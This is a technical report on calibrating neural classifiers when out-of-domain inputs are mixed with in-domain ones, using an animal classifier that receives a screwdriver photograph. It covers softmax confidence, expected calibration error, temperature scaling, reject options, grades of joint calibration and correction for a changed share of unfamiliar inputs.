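# Calibration of neural classifiers on in-domain and out-of-domain data together

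## Softmax confidence, calibration and the option to reject

A classifier assigns each input to one class from a fixed list. Neural classifiers also attach a probability to the answer, which a person or another program can use to decide whether to act on it. Calibration means that these probabilities match how often the answers are correct, so about 80% of the answers with a probability of 0.8 should be correct. Researchers usually check this on inputs from the same source as the training data. In use, a classifier also receives inputs that belong to no class on its list, and any class it assigns to them is wrong.

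*Unified uncertainty calibration* (Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz, 2023) gives the example of a classifier for K animal species, including cow and camel, that receives a photograph of a screwdriver. Photographs of the K species from the classifier's training distribution are in-domain data. The photograph of the screwdriver is out-of-domain because it belongs to none of the K classes, and its correct label is "unknown".

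### From logits to confidence

The last layer of the network computes K raw scores, z₁ to z_K, one for each species. These scores are the logits. They can be any real numbers, positive or negative, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

Suppose there are only three species and a photograph of a cow produces the logits 2 for cow, 1 for camel and 0 for horse. The softmax gives 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The largest, 0.67, is the classifier's confidence.

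Now suppose the screwdriver produces logits of −3, −6 and −7. All three are low, as one would hope, since nothing in the picture looks much like an animal. Yet the confidence that it is a cow is 0.94. The softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so logits of 10, 7 and 6 would have given the same probabilities. Dividing by the sum removes any evidence in the overall level of the logits that no species fits.

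Equal logits would not solve the problem either. Each of the K species would get a probability of 1/K, and because these sum to 1, the output would still imply that the object is certainly one of these animals. Confidence can never fall below 1/K, while the chance that a species name is correct for a screwdriver is zero. This is why Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz hold that such a classifier, however well calibrated, has no mechanism for recognising an input from outside its classes. An extended classifier can at least assign probability to an extra output, K+1, for "unknown".

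### Calibration on one distribution

The standard definition comes from Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. Write Y for the true label, Ŷ for the predicted one and P̂ for the confidence. The classifier is perfectly calibrated if

P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p for every p between 0 and 1.

Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, gives the simplest case of calibration, in which a classifier makes ten predictions, each with confidence 0.7, and seven are correct. The probability in the definition of calibration is taken over a joint distribution of inputs and labels, so a network that is calibrated on one distribution may not be calibrated on another.

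A classifier can also satisfy this definition perfectly when its confidence is useless for finding wrong answers. For example, it could be right 70% of the time and report 0.7 for every picture.

Confidence is a continuous quantity, and a finite test set holds few predictions, if any, at exactly 0.7. The usual way round this is to sort the n test predictions into M bins by confidence, and to compare the accuracy in each bin Bₘ with its mean confidence. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, with each bin weighted by its share of the predictions:

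ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) · |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Here is an invented test on 100 photographs of ten species, with three bins of equal width.

| Confidence | Predictions | Mean confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Share × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/3 | 10 | 0.30 | 4 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 1/3 to 2/3 | 30 | 0.50 | 12 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 2/3 to 1 | 60 | 0.90 | 45 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.09 |

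The ECE is 0.01 + 0.03 + 0.09 = 0.13. Over the whole test, the mean confidence is 0.72 and the accuracy is 0.61. The difference is 0.11, smaller than the ECE, because the classifier is underconfident in the first bin and overconfident in the other two, so the errors partly cancel. Errors can also cancel within a bin, where the ECE doesn't detect them. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) cites earlier work by Kumar and colleagues, which found that binned ECE tends to understate the true error.

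A reliability diagram plots the same table, with confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical. Perfect calibration falls on the diagonal. In the invented test, the first bin lies above the diagonal (underconfident) and the other two lie below it (overconfident). Lane recommends placing each marker at the bin's mean confidence instead of its midpoint, since predictions may cluster on one side of a bin. The plain diagram does not show how many predictions each bin holds, so a large gap between confidence and accuracy may come from only a few predictions.

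### Temperature scaling

Guo and colleagues found that the image classifiers of their time were badly overconfident, and they offered a plausible explanation. Training lowers the negative log-likelihood, a loss that falls as the network assigns more probability to the correct label. Once a large network classifies nearly every training image correctly, training can still lower the loss by pushing those probabilities closer to 1. In one of their training runs, test error kept falling, from 29% to 27%, while the predicted probabilities got worse.

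Their remedy, temperature scaling, divides every logit by one positive number T before the softmax. The developer picks the T that gives the lowest negative log-likelihood on held-out data, without retraining the network. A T above 1 flattens the probabilities. With T = 2, the cow's logits become 1, 0.5 and 0, and the confidence drops from 0.67 to 0.51. Dividing by a positive number cannot change which logit is largest, so the predicted labels and the accuracy stay the same.

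Temperature scaling works remarkably well for such a crude method. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small colour photographs in 100 classes, it cut the ECE of a 110-layer network from 16.53% to 1.26%. A far more flexible method, which fits a full matrix of weights to the logits, overfitted the held-out data and left the same network with an ECE of 25.49%. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (October 2026) still describes temperature scaling as the simplest and most effective method of its kind.

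Later studies found that overconfidence is not universal. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that the newest image models of the time, especially those without convolutions, were among the best calibrated. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found that a later group of models was underconfident on in-domain images. For one of these models, ConvNeXt, temperature scaling reduced the ECE on ImageNet from 0.094 to 0.016.

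Guo and colleagues assume that the held-out data and the test data come from the same distribution. When they do not, temperature scaling can make calibration worse. Hekler and colleagues applied it to another recent model, EVA, and tested the model on artificially corrupted photographs. At the worst level of corruption, its ECE was 0.034 higher than without scaling. Corruption raises confidence relative to accuracy, and scaling had removed the underconfidence that helped offset this effect.

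A temperature of T = 2 lowers the classifier's confidence on the screwdriver from 0.94 to 0.74, but the classifier still labels it a cow. No value of T lowers the confidence below 1/K, where K is the number of classes.

### A blurred cow and a screwdriver

A classifier should still label a blurred photograph of a cow as a cow, but it should reject a photograph of a screwdriver if none of its K classes fits. The first case is an example of covariate shift, in which the inputs look different but the correct labels are still among the K known ones. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples of moving from handwritten to typed characters and from natural images to cartoons. The paper uses the term "semantic shift" for new classes, which the model cannot label correctly. The common term "out-of-distribution" often covers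 both kinds of shift, while "out-of-domain" covers only inputs that belong to none of the K classes.

The two shifts can occur independently. A screwdriver photographed in the same pasture and with the same camera as the training cows is a new class in a familiar style, while a cartoon cow is a familiar class in a new style. Wang, Vaze and Han (2024) treat the two shifts separately in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, and criticise the standard large benchmarks for not separating them adequately. When the unfamiliar classes also come from a different image collection, a detector can score well by responding to image style, and the same detector may then reject blurred images of cows.

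### Two kinds of uncertainty

A second distinction is between aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the outcome, such as label noise or overlapping classes, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge and can in principle be reduced with more information. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate it with a coin toss and the Swahili word "kichwa". A person who knows no Swahili may give even odds both on whether the coin will land heads or tails and on whether the word means head or tail, but study, such as looking the word up in a dictionary, can resolve only the second question.

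For the animal classifier, Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz classify a photograph too blurry for anyone to tell whether it shows a cow or a camel as aleatoric uncertainty, and the screwdriver as epistemic uncertainty. Blur therefore comes up in both distinctions, and its degree matters. A mildly blurred cow is covariate shift and still has a clear answer. When the animal is too blurred to identify, the right output is an even split between cow and camel, which the softmax can express.

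The distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is less clear than the examples suggest. Hüllermeier and Waegeman themselves show that an extra measurement can separate two overlapping classes, so whether uncertainty is "irreducible" depends on what one has chosen to measure. Definitions of epistemic uncertainty also conflict. *Position* (2025), a critique of the distinction, considers a case where only two candidate models remain, each certain of an answer that contradicts the other's. Epistemic uncertainty is then large if it means disagreement between plausible models, but close to zero if it means the number of models remaining. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) finds at least three families of formulas in use under the same name.

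In the common Bayesian version, epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about the network's parameters, and it shrinks as training data accumulate. Li and colleagues point out that it would vanish with unlimited photographs of the known classes, even though unknown classes would still exist. Rejection therefore requires a measure of how unfamiliar the input is. A novelty score u(x) is any number meant to be higher for inputs unlike the training data, and the term does not imply any particular theory of uncertainty.

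### The option to reject

The source of the uncertainty starts to matter once a classifier can decline to answer. C. K. Chow derived the basic rule for rejection in 1957. If a wrong answer has a loss of 1, a right answer 0 and a rejection λ, then answering with a probability p of being right has an expected loss of 1 − p. Rejection therefore has the lower expected loss whenever p is below 1 − λ. With λ = 0.2, the classifier should answer only when p is at least 0.8. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) presents this threshold on the largest class probability as the optimal rule. It is optimal only if the classifier's probabilities are the true ones, which is one reason calibration matters.

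The screwdriver's confidence of 0.94 easily exceeds Chow's threshold. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes ambiguity rejection, for regions where the model cannot capture the correct relation between input and label, from novelty rejection, for inputs too dissimilar to the training examples. Chow's rule is designed for ambiguity. The usual method for novelty is reject-or-classify, which rejects the input when u(x) exceeds a threshold and otherwise reports the ordinary softmax.

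Lowering the novelty threshold rejects more out-of-domain inputs, such as screwdrivers, but also more in-domain ones, such as cows. To compare novelty scores without choosing a threshold, researchers plot the share of out-of-domain inputs rejected against the share of in-domain inputs rejected at every threshold, and measure the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) this produces. The AUROC equals the chance that a random out-of-domain input has a higher novelty score than a random in-domain one, with ties counting half. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. Suppose three tools score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and four animals score 0.5, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. The tool scores higher in ten of the twelve possible pairs, so the AUROC is 10/12, or about 0.83.

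AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Squaring all seven scores in the example would leave it at 0.83, so a high AUROC is not evidence that the scores can serve as probabilities.

### Maximum softmax probability as the baseline

Researchers still compare new novelty detectors with a baseline that treats low softmax confidence as a sign of novelty. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) tested this baseline on images, text and speech in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. They fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, and its mean confidence was 91%, far too high for inputs that contain no digit. Confidence still distinguished noise from digits well, with an AUROC of 90%, because real digits mostly received even higher confidence. They warned that the softmax probability can mislead when "viewed in isolation", and recommended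 it only for telling one group of inputs from another.

Softmax confidence did not always separate in-domain from out-of-domain text. A part-of-speech tagger trained on the *Wall Street Journal* had a mean confidence of 93% on weblogs, and its confidence distinguished them from in-domain text with an AUROC of only 61%. The authors noted that the weblogs were unusually close to the training text.

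Softmax confidence can detect unfamiliar inputs, although the softmax has no obvious means of doing so. In *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021) report AUROCs from 75% to 99% for this task across datasets and network designs, and typical gains of only 1 to 5 points from methods designed to capture uncertainty. Their explanation is that a deep network filters its input for the features that separate the known classes. An unfamiliar object tends to have few of these features, or to have them in odd combinations, so the activations in the last layer are weaker. Weaker activations shrink the logits, which lowers confidence as a higher temperature would.

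This tendency is not guaranteed. Pearce and colleagues cite a proof by Hein and colleagues that, for a common type of network, magnifying an input enough drives the confidence arbitrarily close to 1. For ordinary images, they attribute failures to overlap between the network's internal representations of familiar and unfamiliar objects. Li and colleagues call the 2016 baseline still highly competitive, but when they tested it and similar scores on 14 ImageNet models, thresholds that accepted 95% of in-domain images also accepted, on average, more than 60% of out-of-domain ones.

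## What it means to be calibrated on in-domain and out-of-domain data together

AUROC and rejection rates treat in-domain inputs, such as animals, and out-of-domain inputs, such as screwdrivers, as two separate groups. Calibration is defined over a single distribution of inputs and labels, so a definition of joint calibration must first specify how often the classifier receives each kind of input.

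### The test mixture

The usual model is a mixture. With probability 1 − π, the test draws an in-domain pair (x, y), which is a photograph and its species. With probability π, it draws an out-of-domain photograph x, whose label is K+1. Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, define the mixture this way. In the notation used here, it is

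p(x, y) = (1 − π) · p_in(x, y) for y = 1, …, K

p(x, y) = π · p_out(x) for y = K+1

Setting π to zero gives back ordinary classification. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses the same mixture and puts everything unfamiliar into one large class, because the classifier doesn't need to tell unfamiliar classes apart. The paper also assumes that the training data contain only known classes and that π is unknown, which is realistic for most applications. Joint calibration is a property of the classifier on the test mixture, so the definition makes sense even when the developer cannot sample from that mixture. Measuring it is harder because it requires choosing π and the out-of-domain data.

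The label K+1 depends on where an input came from. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) makes this explicit by ignoring the species and keeping only a yes/no pseudolabel that records which of the two distributions produced x. Labeling by source works only if the out-of-domain collection contains none of the K species. If it contains a few cows, the test counts the correct answer "cow" as an error.

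### The ideal output

An extended classifier outputs K+1 probabilities. The best it could do is to report the true probability of each label given the photograph, and Bayes' rule shows what that is. Let p_in(x) and p_out(x) be the densities of in-domain and out-of-domain inputs at x, which describe how readily each source produces a photograph like this one. Then

P(unknown | x) = π · p_out(x) / (π · p_out(x) + (1 − π) · p_in(x))

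Dividing top and bottom by p_in(x), and writing g(x) for the ratio p_out(x) / p_in(x), gives

P(unknown | x) = π · g(x) / (π · g(x) + 1 − π)

If the in-domain source never produces such a photograph, g(x) is infinite and the probability is 1. The known classes share whatever probability is left, in the same proportions as before. Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, derive this for each species k:

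P(k | x) = (1 − P(unknown | x)) · p_in(k | x)

Here p_in(k | x) is the probability of species k if the photograph is in-domain. The photograph from the previous section has in-domain probabilities of 0.67 for cow, 0.24 for camel and 0.09 for horse. If one input in ten is out-of-domain (π = 0.1), the ideal output for this photograph depends on g(x) as follows.

| g(x) | Unknown | Cow | Camel | Horse |
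|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| 9 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| 81 | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

When g(x) = 1, the photograph gives no evidence about its source, and the unknown class keeps its starting probability of 0.1. For that probability to reach 0.5, the photograph has to be nine times as likely under the out-of-domain source as under the in-domain source.

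Doubt about the species also affects which label is most probable. If cow is the only plausible species, "unknown" becomes the most probable label once its probability exceeds 1/2. If cow and camel are equally likely, each gets half of the remaining probability, so "unknown" only needs to exceed 1/3. A reject-or-classify rule doesn't account for this because it rejects based on the novelty score alone.

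An almost black photograph could be equally likely to show an animal or a non-animal. But for most clear photographs, the full image is enough to tell which it is, and g(x) is close to zero or very large. Fang and colleagues study the case where the two sources do not overlap at all, so the ideal probability for "unknown" is always 0 or 1.

Intermediate values matter in practice mainly because no classifier has access to g(x). A classifier works from a summary of the photograph, such as a novelty score, and some photographs of cows and screwdrivers will have the same score. The formula still holds if g is the ratio of the two densities of the score, and the result is the probability of "unknown" given the score.

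*Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) describes a network component that uses three features of each input to estimate the probability that the input is in-domain. The paper proves that, among all functions of those features, the true probability given the features has the lowest expected loss. The proof that training finds this function relies on the strong assumption that the in-domain and out-of-domain examples are drawn from their joint distribution, which requires the right out-of-domain data in the right proportion.

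### Four grades of joint calibration

Joint calibration is a weaker requirement than producing the ideal output. It requires only that the classifier's reported probabilities match the frequencies on the mixture, and it has several versions, depending on which probabilities are checked. Here s(X) is the vector of K+1 reported probabilities and q(X) is its "unknown" entry. As before, Ŷ is the predicted label and P̂ is the confidence, but Ŷ may now be K+1.

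| Grade | Condition on the mixture |
|---|---|
| Confidence calibration | P(Y = Ŷ \| P̂ = p) = p |
| Top-label calibration | P(Y = Ŷ \| P̂ = p, Ŷ = k) = p for every label k, including K+1 |
| "Unknown" as a yes/no event | P(Y = K+1 \| q(X) = p) = p |
| Whole-vector calibration | P(Y = k \| s(X) = v) = vₖ for every label k and every vector v |

Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz judge an extended classifier by the first and weakest of these, measuring the ECE of its confidence on the mixture. Suppose the classifier reports a confidence of 0.8 on 200 inputs, naming a species for 100 of them and rejecting the other 100.

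| Decision at confidence 0.8 | Inputs | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names a species | 100 | 60 | 0.60 |
| Rejects | 100 | 100 | 1.00 |
| Both together | 200 | 160 | 0.80 |

The pool is perfectly calibrated and adds nothing to the ECE because the rejections are underconfident, the answers are overconfident, and the two errors cancel. But a person who acts on the species names gets 40 wrong answers in a hundred, when a confidence of 0.8 implies 20. Under Chow's rule with a rejection loss of 0.2, answering at a confidence of 0.8 should have an expected loss no higher than rejecting. Here the expected loss is 0.4, twice as high.

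The same cancellation can occur between any two labels. In *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions*, Gupta and Ramdas (2021) give the example of a classifier that reports 0.6 for every patient. Its predictions of one disease are right 20% of the time, and its predictions of another are right 100% of the time. If the two predictions are equally common, the ordinary ECE is zero. They propose top-label calibration, which compares confidence with accuracy separately for each predicted label. The top-label error in this example is 0.4. They also show that the ordinary ECE never exceeds the top-label version. In the animal example, splitting the inputs by predicted label gives an error of at least 0.2.

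Real networks, too, can be well calibrated on average but poorly calibrated for individual classes. Gupta and Ramdas tested a 50-layer network on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of small photographs. Among predictions with a confidence between 0.5 and 0.6, the mean confidence was 0.545 and the accuracy nearly matched it. Yet among these predictions, the network was right about 20% of the time when it predicted one class and about 90% when it predicted another. Across four network designs, the top-label calibration error was often two to three times the ordinary ECE. Those tests contained no out-of-domain data. An "unknown" label probably makes the problem worse, since correct rejections of obvious outliers can offset bad answers when a test set contains many such outliers.

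The names of these grades are inconsistent. Lane lists "top-label" as another name for confidence calibration, a usage that Gupta and Ramdas set out to correct. He also calls whole-vector calibration "joint", meaning jointly over the classes. In this report, "joint" refers to in-domain and out-of-domain data together, and each of the four grades is a form of joint calibration.

Top-label calibration tests the "unknown" probability only when "unknown" is the predicted label, so that probability can be wrong when another label is predicted. Suppose a classifier gives each of 100 photographs a probability of 0.7 for cow, 0.2 for camel and 0.1 for unknown, and that 70 of them show cows and 30 show no animal. "Cow" is right 70% of the time, which matches its probability, so these predictions satisfy top-label calibration. But a user who sends a photograph to an expert whenever the "unknown" probability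 exceeds 0.2 would send none of them, although 30 should go.

The yes/no check detects this. It merges the K species into one group and tests whether the reported probability of "unknown" matches how often inputs are unknown. *Evaluating model calibration in classification* (Vaicenavicius, Widmann and colleagues, 2019) allows any such grouping of classes in its general framework. Since q(X) is a single number, an ordinary reliability diagram is enough for the test.

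The yes/no check has the opposite limitation. If the classifier labeled every cow as a camel, q(X) and the result of the check would stay the same. Neither condition implies the other, so it makes sense to test both.

Whole-vector calibration implies all the other grades. If the class frequencies match the predicted probabilities for every complete vector, they also match on average over all vectors that share a particular entry, such as 0.3 for "unknown". In *A Calibration Test for Evaluating Set-Based Epistemic Uncertainty Representations*, Jürgens, Mortier and colleagues (2025) call whole-vector calibration the strongest notion of calibration and confidence calibration the weakest.

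The reverse does not hold. Vaicenavicius and colleagues construct a three-class counterexample in which the classifier outputs each of six vectors equally often. The classes are only numbered, so one can read them as cow, camel and unknown.

| Predicted label | Cow (reported / true) | Camel (reported / true) | Unknown (reported / true) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camel | 10% / 0% | 60% / 70% | 30% / 30% |
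| Camel | 30% / 40% | 60% / 50% | 10% / 10% |
| Cow | 60% / 70% | 10% / 0% | 30% / 30% |
| Cow | 60% / 50% | 30% / 40% | 10% / 10% |
| Unknown | 10% / 20% | 30% / 20% | 60% / 60% |
| Unknown | 30% / 20% | 10% / 20% | 60% / 60% |

The classifier's confidence is always 60%. When it predicts camel, the prediction is right 70% of the time in one row and 50% in another, which averages to 60%. The same is true for cow, and the "unknown" column is correct in every row. So this classifier satisfies the three weaker grades, but in the first row it assigns a 10% chance to cow for photographs that never show one.

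Errors of this kind matter when the right action depends on the less likely labels. Vaicenavicius and colleagues imagine a self-driving car whose classifier reports a 90% chance that there is no creature ahead. The remaining 10% might be for a person or for an animal, and the car should perhaps behave differently in the two cases. Confidence calibration concerns only the 90%, so it doesn't test whether the classifier divides the remaining 10% correctly between them.

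Whole-vector calibration is nearly impossible to test for most classifiers. The number of bins needed to cover all possible vectors grows exponentially with the number of classes, so most bins would be empty. Gupta and Ramdas put the limit at about four or five classes, and an extended classifier for ImageNet has 1,001 outputs. Even top-label calibration needs many predictions for each label. With few test data, one can at least check accepted and rejected inputs separately, which is enough to reveal the problem in the example with 200 inputs.

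As with ordinary calibration, none of the four grades requires the classifier to be useful. Vaicenavicius and colleagues prove that a classifier has whole-vector calibration if it outputs the true label frequencies given the value of any function of the input, even a constant one. With ten equally common species and π = 0.1, a classifier based on a constant function assigns 0.09 to each species and 0.10 to "unknown" on every photograph. It rejects every photograph with a confidence of 0.10 and is right 10% of the time, so its joint calibration is perfect. Calibration results should therefore be reported with a measure of accuracy or separation.

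### Other uses of "calibrated" for unfamiliar data

Papers that claim calibration on out-of-distribution data often mean something else. Three other meanings are common, and all three keep the ordinary K-class softmax.

One approach mixes the two kinds of data without adding an "unknown" output and counts every prediction on an out-of-domain input as wrong. The network should therefore have low confidence on those inputs. *Towards Maximizing the Representation Gap between In-Domain & Out-of-Distribution Examples* (2020) measures calibration error this way on 5,000 in-domain and 5,000 out-of-domain test images, so π is 0.5.

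Under this definition, the right confidence for a photograph is the probability that the named species is correct on the mixture, which equals (1 − P(unknown | x)) times the largest in-domain probability. In the last row of the table of ideal outputs, this confidence is 0.07. A softmax over three species cannot output a confidence that low, because its confidence is always at least 1/K, which is 1/3 here.

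The floor on confidence can make calibration impossible. If a classifier has two classes and π = 0.6, its accuracy on the mixture is at most 0.4, since it gets every out-of-domain input wrong, while its mean confidence is at least 0.5. The ECE is then at least 0.1, whatever the network outputs. With 1,000 classes the floor is 0.001 and hardly affects the ECE.

A second difficulty is the choice of data. In the 2020 paper, the out-of-domain images for the CIFAR-10 classifier come from STL-10, which shares nine of its ten classes with CIFAR-10. Most of those images are examples of covariate shift in the sense used here, so a classifier that labels an STL-10 ship as a ship with high confidence is behaving correctly.

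Counting accepted out-of-domain inputs as errors is sensible in itself. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) do this in *From Misclassifications to Outliers* to evaluate classifiers that can reject inputs. They define precision as the share of accepted inputs that are in-domain and correctly classified, so correct rejections cannot mask errors among the accepted inputs. In the example with 200 inputs, precision would be 60% despite the 100 correct rejections.

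**Requiring a uniform output.** In *Calibrated Language Model Fine-Tuning for In- and Out-of-Distribution Data*, Kong, Jiang and colleagues (2020) require ordinary calibration on in-domain text and an equal probability (1/K) for every class on out-of-domain text. The language model BERT's results on news articles from 15 categories justified their concern about overconfidence. BERT was more accurate than an older convolutional network (87.4% against 83.9%), but its ECE was higher (9.5% against 4.0%), and it was often confident about articles from five categories it had never seen.

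A uniform output is a reasonable warning signal, but it is not a calibrated probability. For an article on an unseen topic, it gives each of the 15 known topics a probability of about 0.07, when the true probability is zero. It is also the same for an unfamiliar input as for a familiar one that might belong to any class. If the classes are cow and camel, a screwdriver and an animal too blurred to identify would both get 0.5 for each class.

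Bitterwolf and colleagues work out what happens when a network learns from this kind of target. They analyse a loss that rewards correct labels on in-domain data and uniform outputs on out-of-domain data, which is the loss behind a popular training method, Outlier Exposure. If the loss weights the two kinds of data by their shares in the mixture, the best possible output for species k is

P(in-domain | x) · p_in(k | x) + P(unknown | x) / K

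The first term is the correct probability on the mixture. The second comes from dividing the probability of "unknown" equally among the species. In the example with g(x) = 9, the ideal extended output is 0.33 for cow, 0.12 for camel, 0.05 for horse and 0.50 for unknown. The uniform target changes the species probabilities to 0.50, 0.29 and 0.21. Each species' probability is too high by 0.17, and a reader can't tell from the three numbers that the photograph has an even chance of showing no animal. The overstatement shrinks as K grows, but the output still omits the probability of "unknown".

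Some researchers use the uniform target only as a means to another goal. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) adds a small set of unrelated images, labelled with uniform probabilities, to the in-domain data when fitting a temperature. It does this to improve calibration on shifted images of the known classes.

*Domain-adaptive and Subgroup-specific Cascaded Temperature Regression for Out-of-distribution Calibration* (2024) uses "out-of-distribution calibration" to mean **calibration under covariate shift**. For example, a classifier's confidence on blurred images of cows should match its accuracy on them. No test input has "unknown" as its correct label, so good results don't show whether the classifier is calibrated on objects outside its classes, such as screwdrivers.

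The two-part mixture also leaves out blurred photographs of cows, which come from neither the training distribution nor an unknown class. If they occur in deployment, the mixture needs a third part in which the labels are the known species. Without it, the formula for P(unknown | x) can be badly wrong for these photographs, because p_in(x) may be tiny for a heavily blurred photograph whatever it shows.

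The definitions also disagree about what a classifier should do with an obvious screwdriver.

| Meaning of "calibrated" | Outputs | Test data | Ideal response to an obvious screwdriver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint calibration, with the ideal output | K+1 | Mixture with share π | "Unknown", with probability near 1 |
| Every out-of-domain prediction is wrong | K | Mixture with share π | Confidence 0, but the floor is 1/K |
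| Uniform output | K | In-domain and out-of-domain, separately | 1/K for every class |
| Covariate shift | K | Shifted inputs from known classes | Undefined |

### Calibration of the whole and of its parts

A jointly calibrated classifier is normally miscalibrated on in-domain data alone and on out-of-domain data alone, so joint calibration can't be tested on each kind of data separately.

An extended classifier can be calibrated on in-domain and out-of-domain data together without being calibrated on either alone. If it is calibrated on the combined data, then half of the photographs to which it assigns a probability of 0.5 for "unknown" show one of the K species, and half do not. The observed rate of "unknown" is 0 among the in-domain photographs and 1 among the out-of-domain ones, so the assigned probability is 0.5 too high for the first group and 0.5 too low for the second.

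The argument holds for any value strictly between 0 and 1. "Unknown" is never the correct label for in-domain data, so a classifier is calibrated on that data alone only if it always gives "unknown" a probability of 0. To be calibrated on out-of-domain data alone, it must always give "unknown" a probability of 1. A classifier can meet both conditions only if it separates the two kinds of data perfectly and with complete certainty.

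One can say how large the errors on the parts will be relative to each other. If the yes/no event is calibrated, the mean of q(X) over the mixture must equal π. It follows that

(1 − π) · (mean of q on in-domain data) = π · (mean of 1 − q on out-of-domain data)

Suppose π = 0.1 and the classifier gives in-domain photographs an average "unknown" probability of 0.05. The left side is then 0.045, so the mean of 1 − q on out-of-domain data has to be 0.45. This means the classifier gives screwdrivers and other unfamiliar objects an average "unknown" probability of only 0.55. A test on out-of-domain data alone would find a gap of 0.45 and suggest a serious fault, although the probabilities are correct for this mixture. When out-of-domain inputs are rare, a small amount of doubt about the many animals has to balance a large amount of doubt about the few other objects.

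The species probabilities shift too. If a group of photographs each get 0.6 for cow and 0.4 for unknown, and both probabilities are correct on the mixture, then every in-domain photograph in the group is a cow. The classifier therefore looks underconfident on in-domain data alone. Dividing each species' probability in the ideal output by 1 − P(unknown | x) recovers the in-domain probabilities p_in(k | x), which are calibrated on in-domain data. Comparing an extended classifier with an ordinary one on in-domain data is fair only after a correction of this kind.

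Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz define their ECE on the mixture of in-domain and out-of-domain data, but their main results give it separately for each dataset. For a reject-or-classify rule that uses the largest logit as its measure of familiarity, the ECE was 6.2% on held-out ImageNet photographs and 40.3% on NINCO, a set of photographs that resemble ImageNet's but belong to none of its classes. Neither figure measures joint calibration. A classifier that rejected every input with a confidence of 1 would have an ECE of zero on NINCO, but a classifier with perfect joint calibration would usually have a higher ECE there.

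The separate ECEs do set an upper limit on the ECE of the mixture. With the same bins throughout, the mixture's ECE is at most (1 − π) times the in-domain ECE plus π times the out-of-domain ECE, because combining the datasets can cancel errors within a bin but cannot add new ones. For the two values above, this limit is 9.6% when π = 0.1 and 23.3% when π = 0.5. The limit can be very loose. For the photographs with an "unknown" probability of 0.5, the calibration error is 0.5 on each part and zero on the mixture.

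## How the choice and share of out-of-domain data change the answer

The right probability of "unknown" for a photograph depends on the mixture as well as on the photograph. Suppose that at some input x the in-domain density is 0.2 and the out-of-domain density is 0.6. If a quarter of all inputs are out-of-domain (π = 0.25), Bayes' rule gives

P(unknown | x) = 0.25 · 0.6 / (0.25 · 0.6 + 0.75 · 0.2) = 0.50

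If only one input in twenty is out-of-domain (π = 0.05), it gives

P(unknown | x) = 0.05 · 0.6 / (0.05 · 0.6 + 0.95 · 0.2) = 0.136

The photograph and both densities are the same in the two cases, but a confidence of 0.50 for such inputs is right on the first mixture and far too high on the second. Joint calibration therefore depends on the mixture as well as the classifier, and a claim of joint calibration is incomplete without a statement of which mixture was used.

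### Correcting for a new share

The effect of π is easiest to see in odds, which are a probability divided by one minus that probability. With g(x) for the ratio of the out-of-domain density to the in-domain density, as before,

odds of unknown = π / (1 − π) · g(x)

Moving from a share π to a new share π′ changes only the first factor, so

new odds = old odds · [π′ / (1 − π′)] / [π / (1 − π)]

In the example, the old odds are 1 and the multiplier is (0.05/0.95) / (0.25/0.75) = 0.158, so the new odds are 0.158, which is a probability of 0.136.

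This is a special case of a correction for changed class frequencies, which *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, 2002) already describes as well known. The correction multiplies each class's probability by the ratio of its new share to its old one, then rescales the results to sum to 1. The paper motivates it with a medical study that has equal numbers of sick and healthy people. A model trained on that sample will give probabilities of disease that are too high if the disease is much rarer in the population.

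The correction works even if the classifier's output is not ideal. If its "unknown" probability is calibrated as a yes/no event at one share of out-of-domain data, the corrected probability is calibrated at the new share. If only its confidence is calibrated, the corrected confidence may not be, because errors that cancel at one share may not cancel at another.

The multiplier is the same for every input, so it doesn't change their order. Bitterwolf and colleagues prove that the ideal in-domain probability gives the same AUROC for any assumed share π. A good AUROC is therefore no evidence that the developer assumed the right π.

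All of this assumes that the density within each class stays the same. That is plausible for a disease that becomes rarer without changing its symptoms, but much less so for "unknown", which is whatever the K known classes leave out. If an animal classifier moves from a farm to a workshop, its inputs will include more non-animals, and different ones. The table shows the right probability at the same input, with the in-domain density still at 0.2.

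| Out-of-domain density at x | π = 0.25 | π = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
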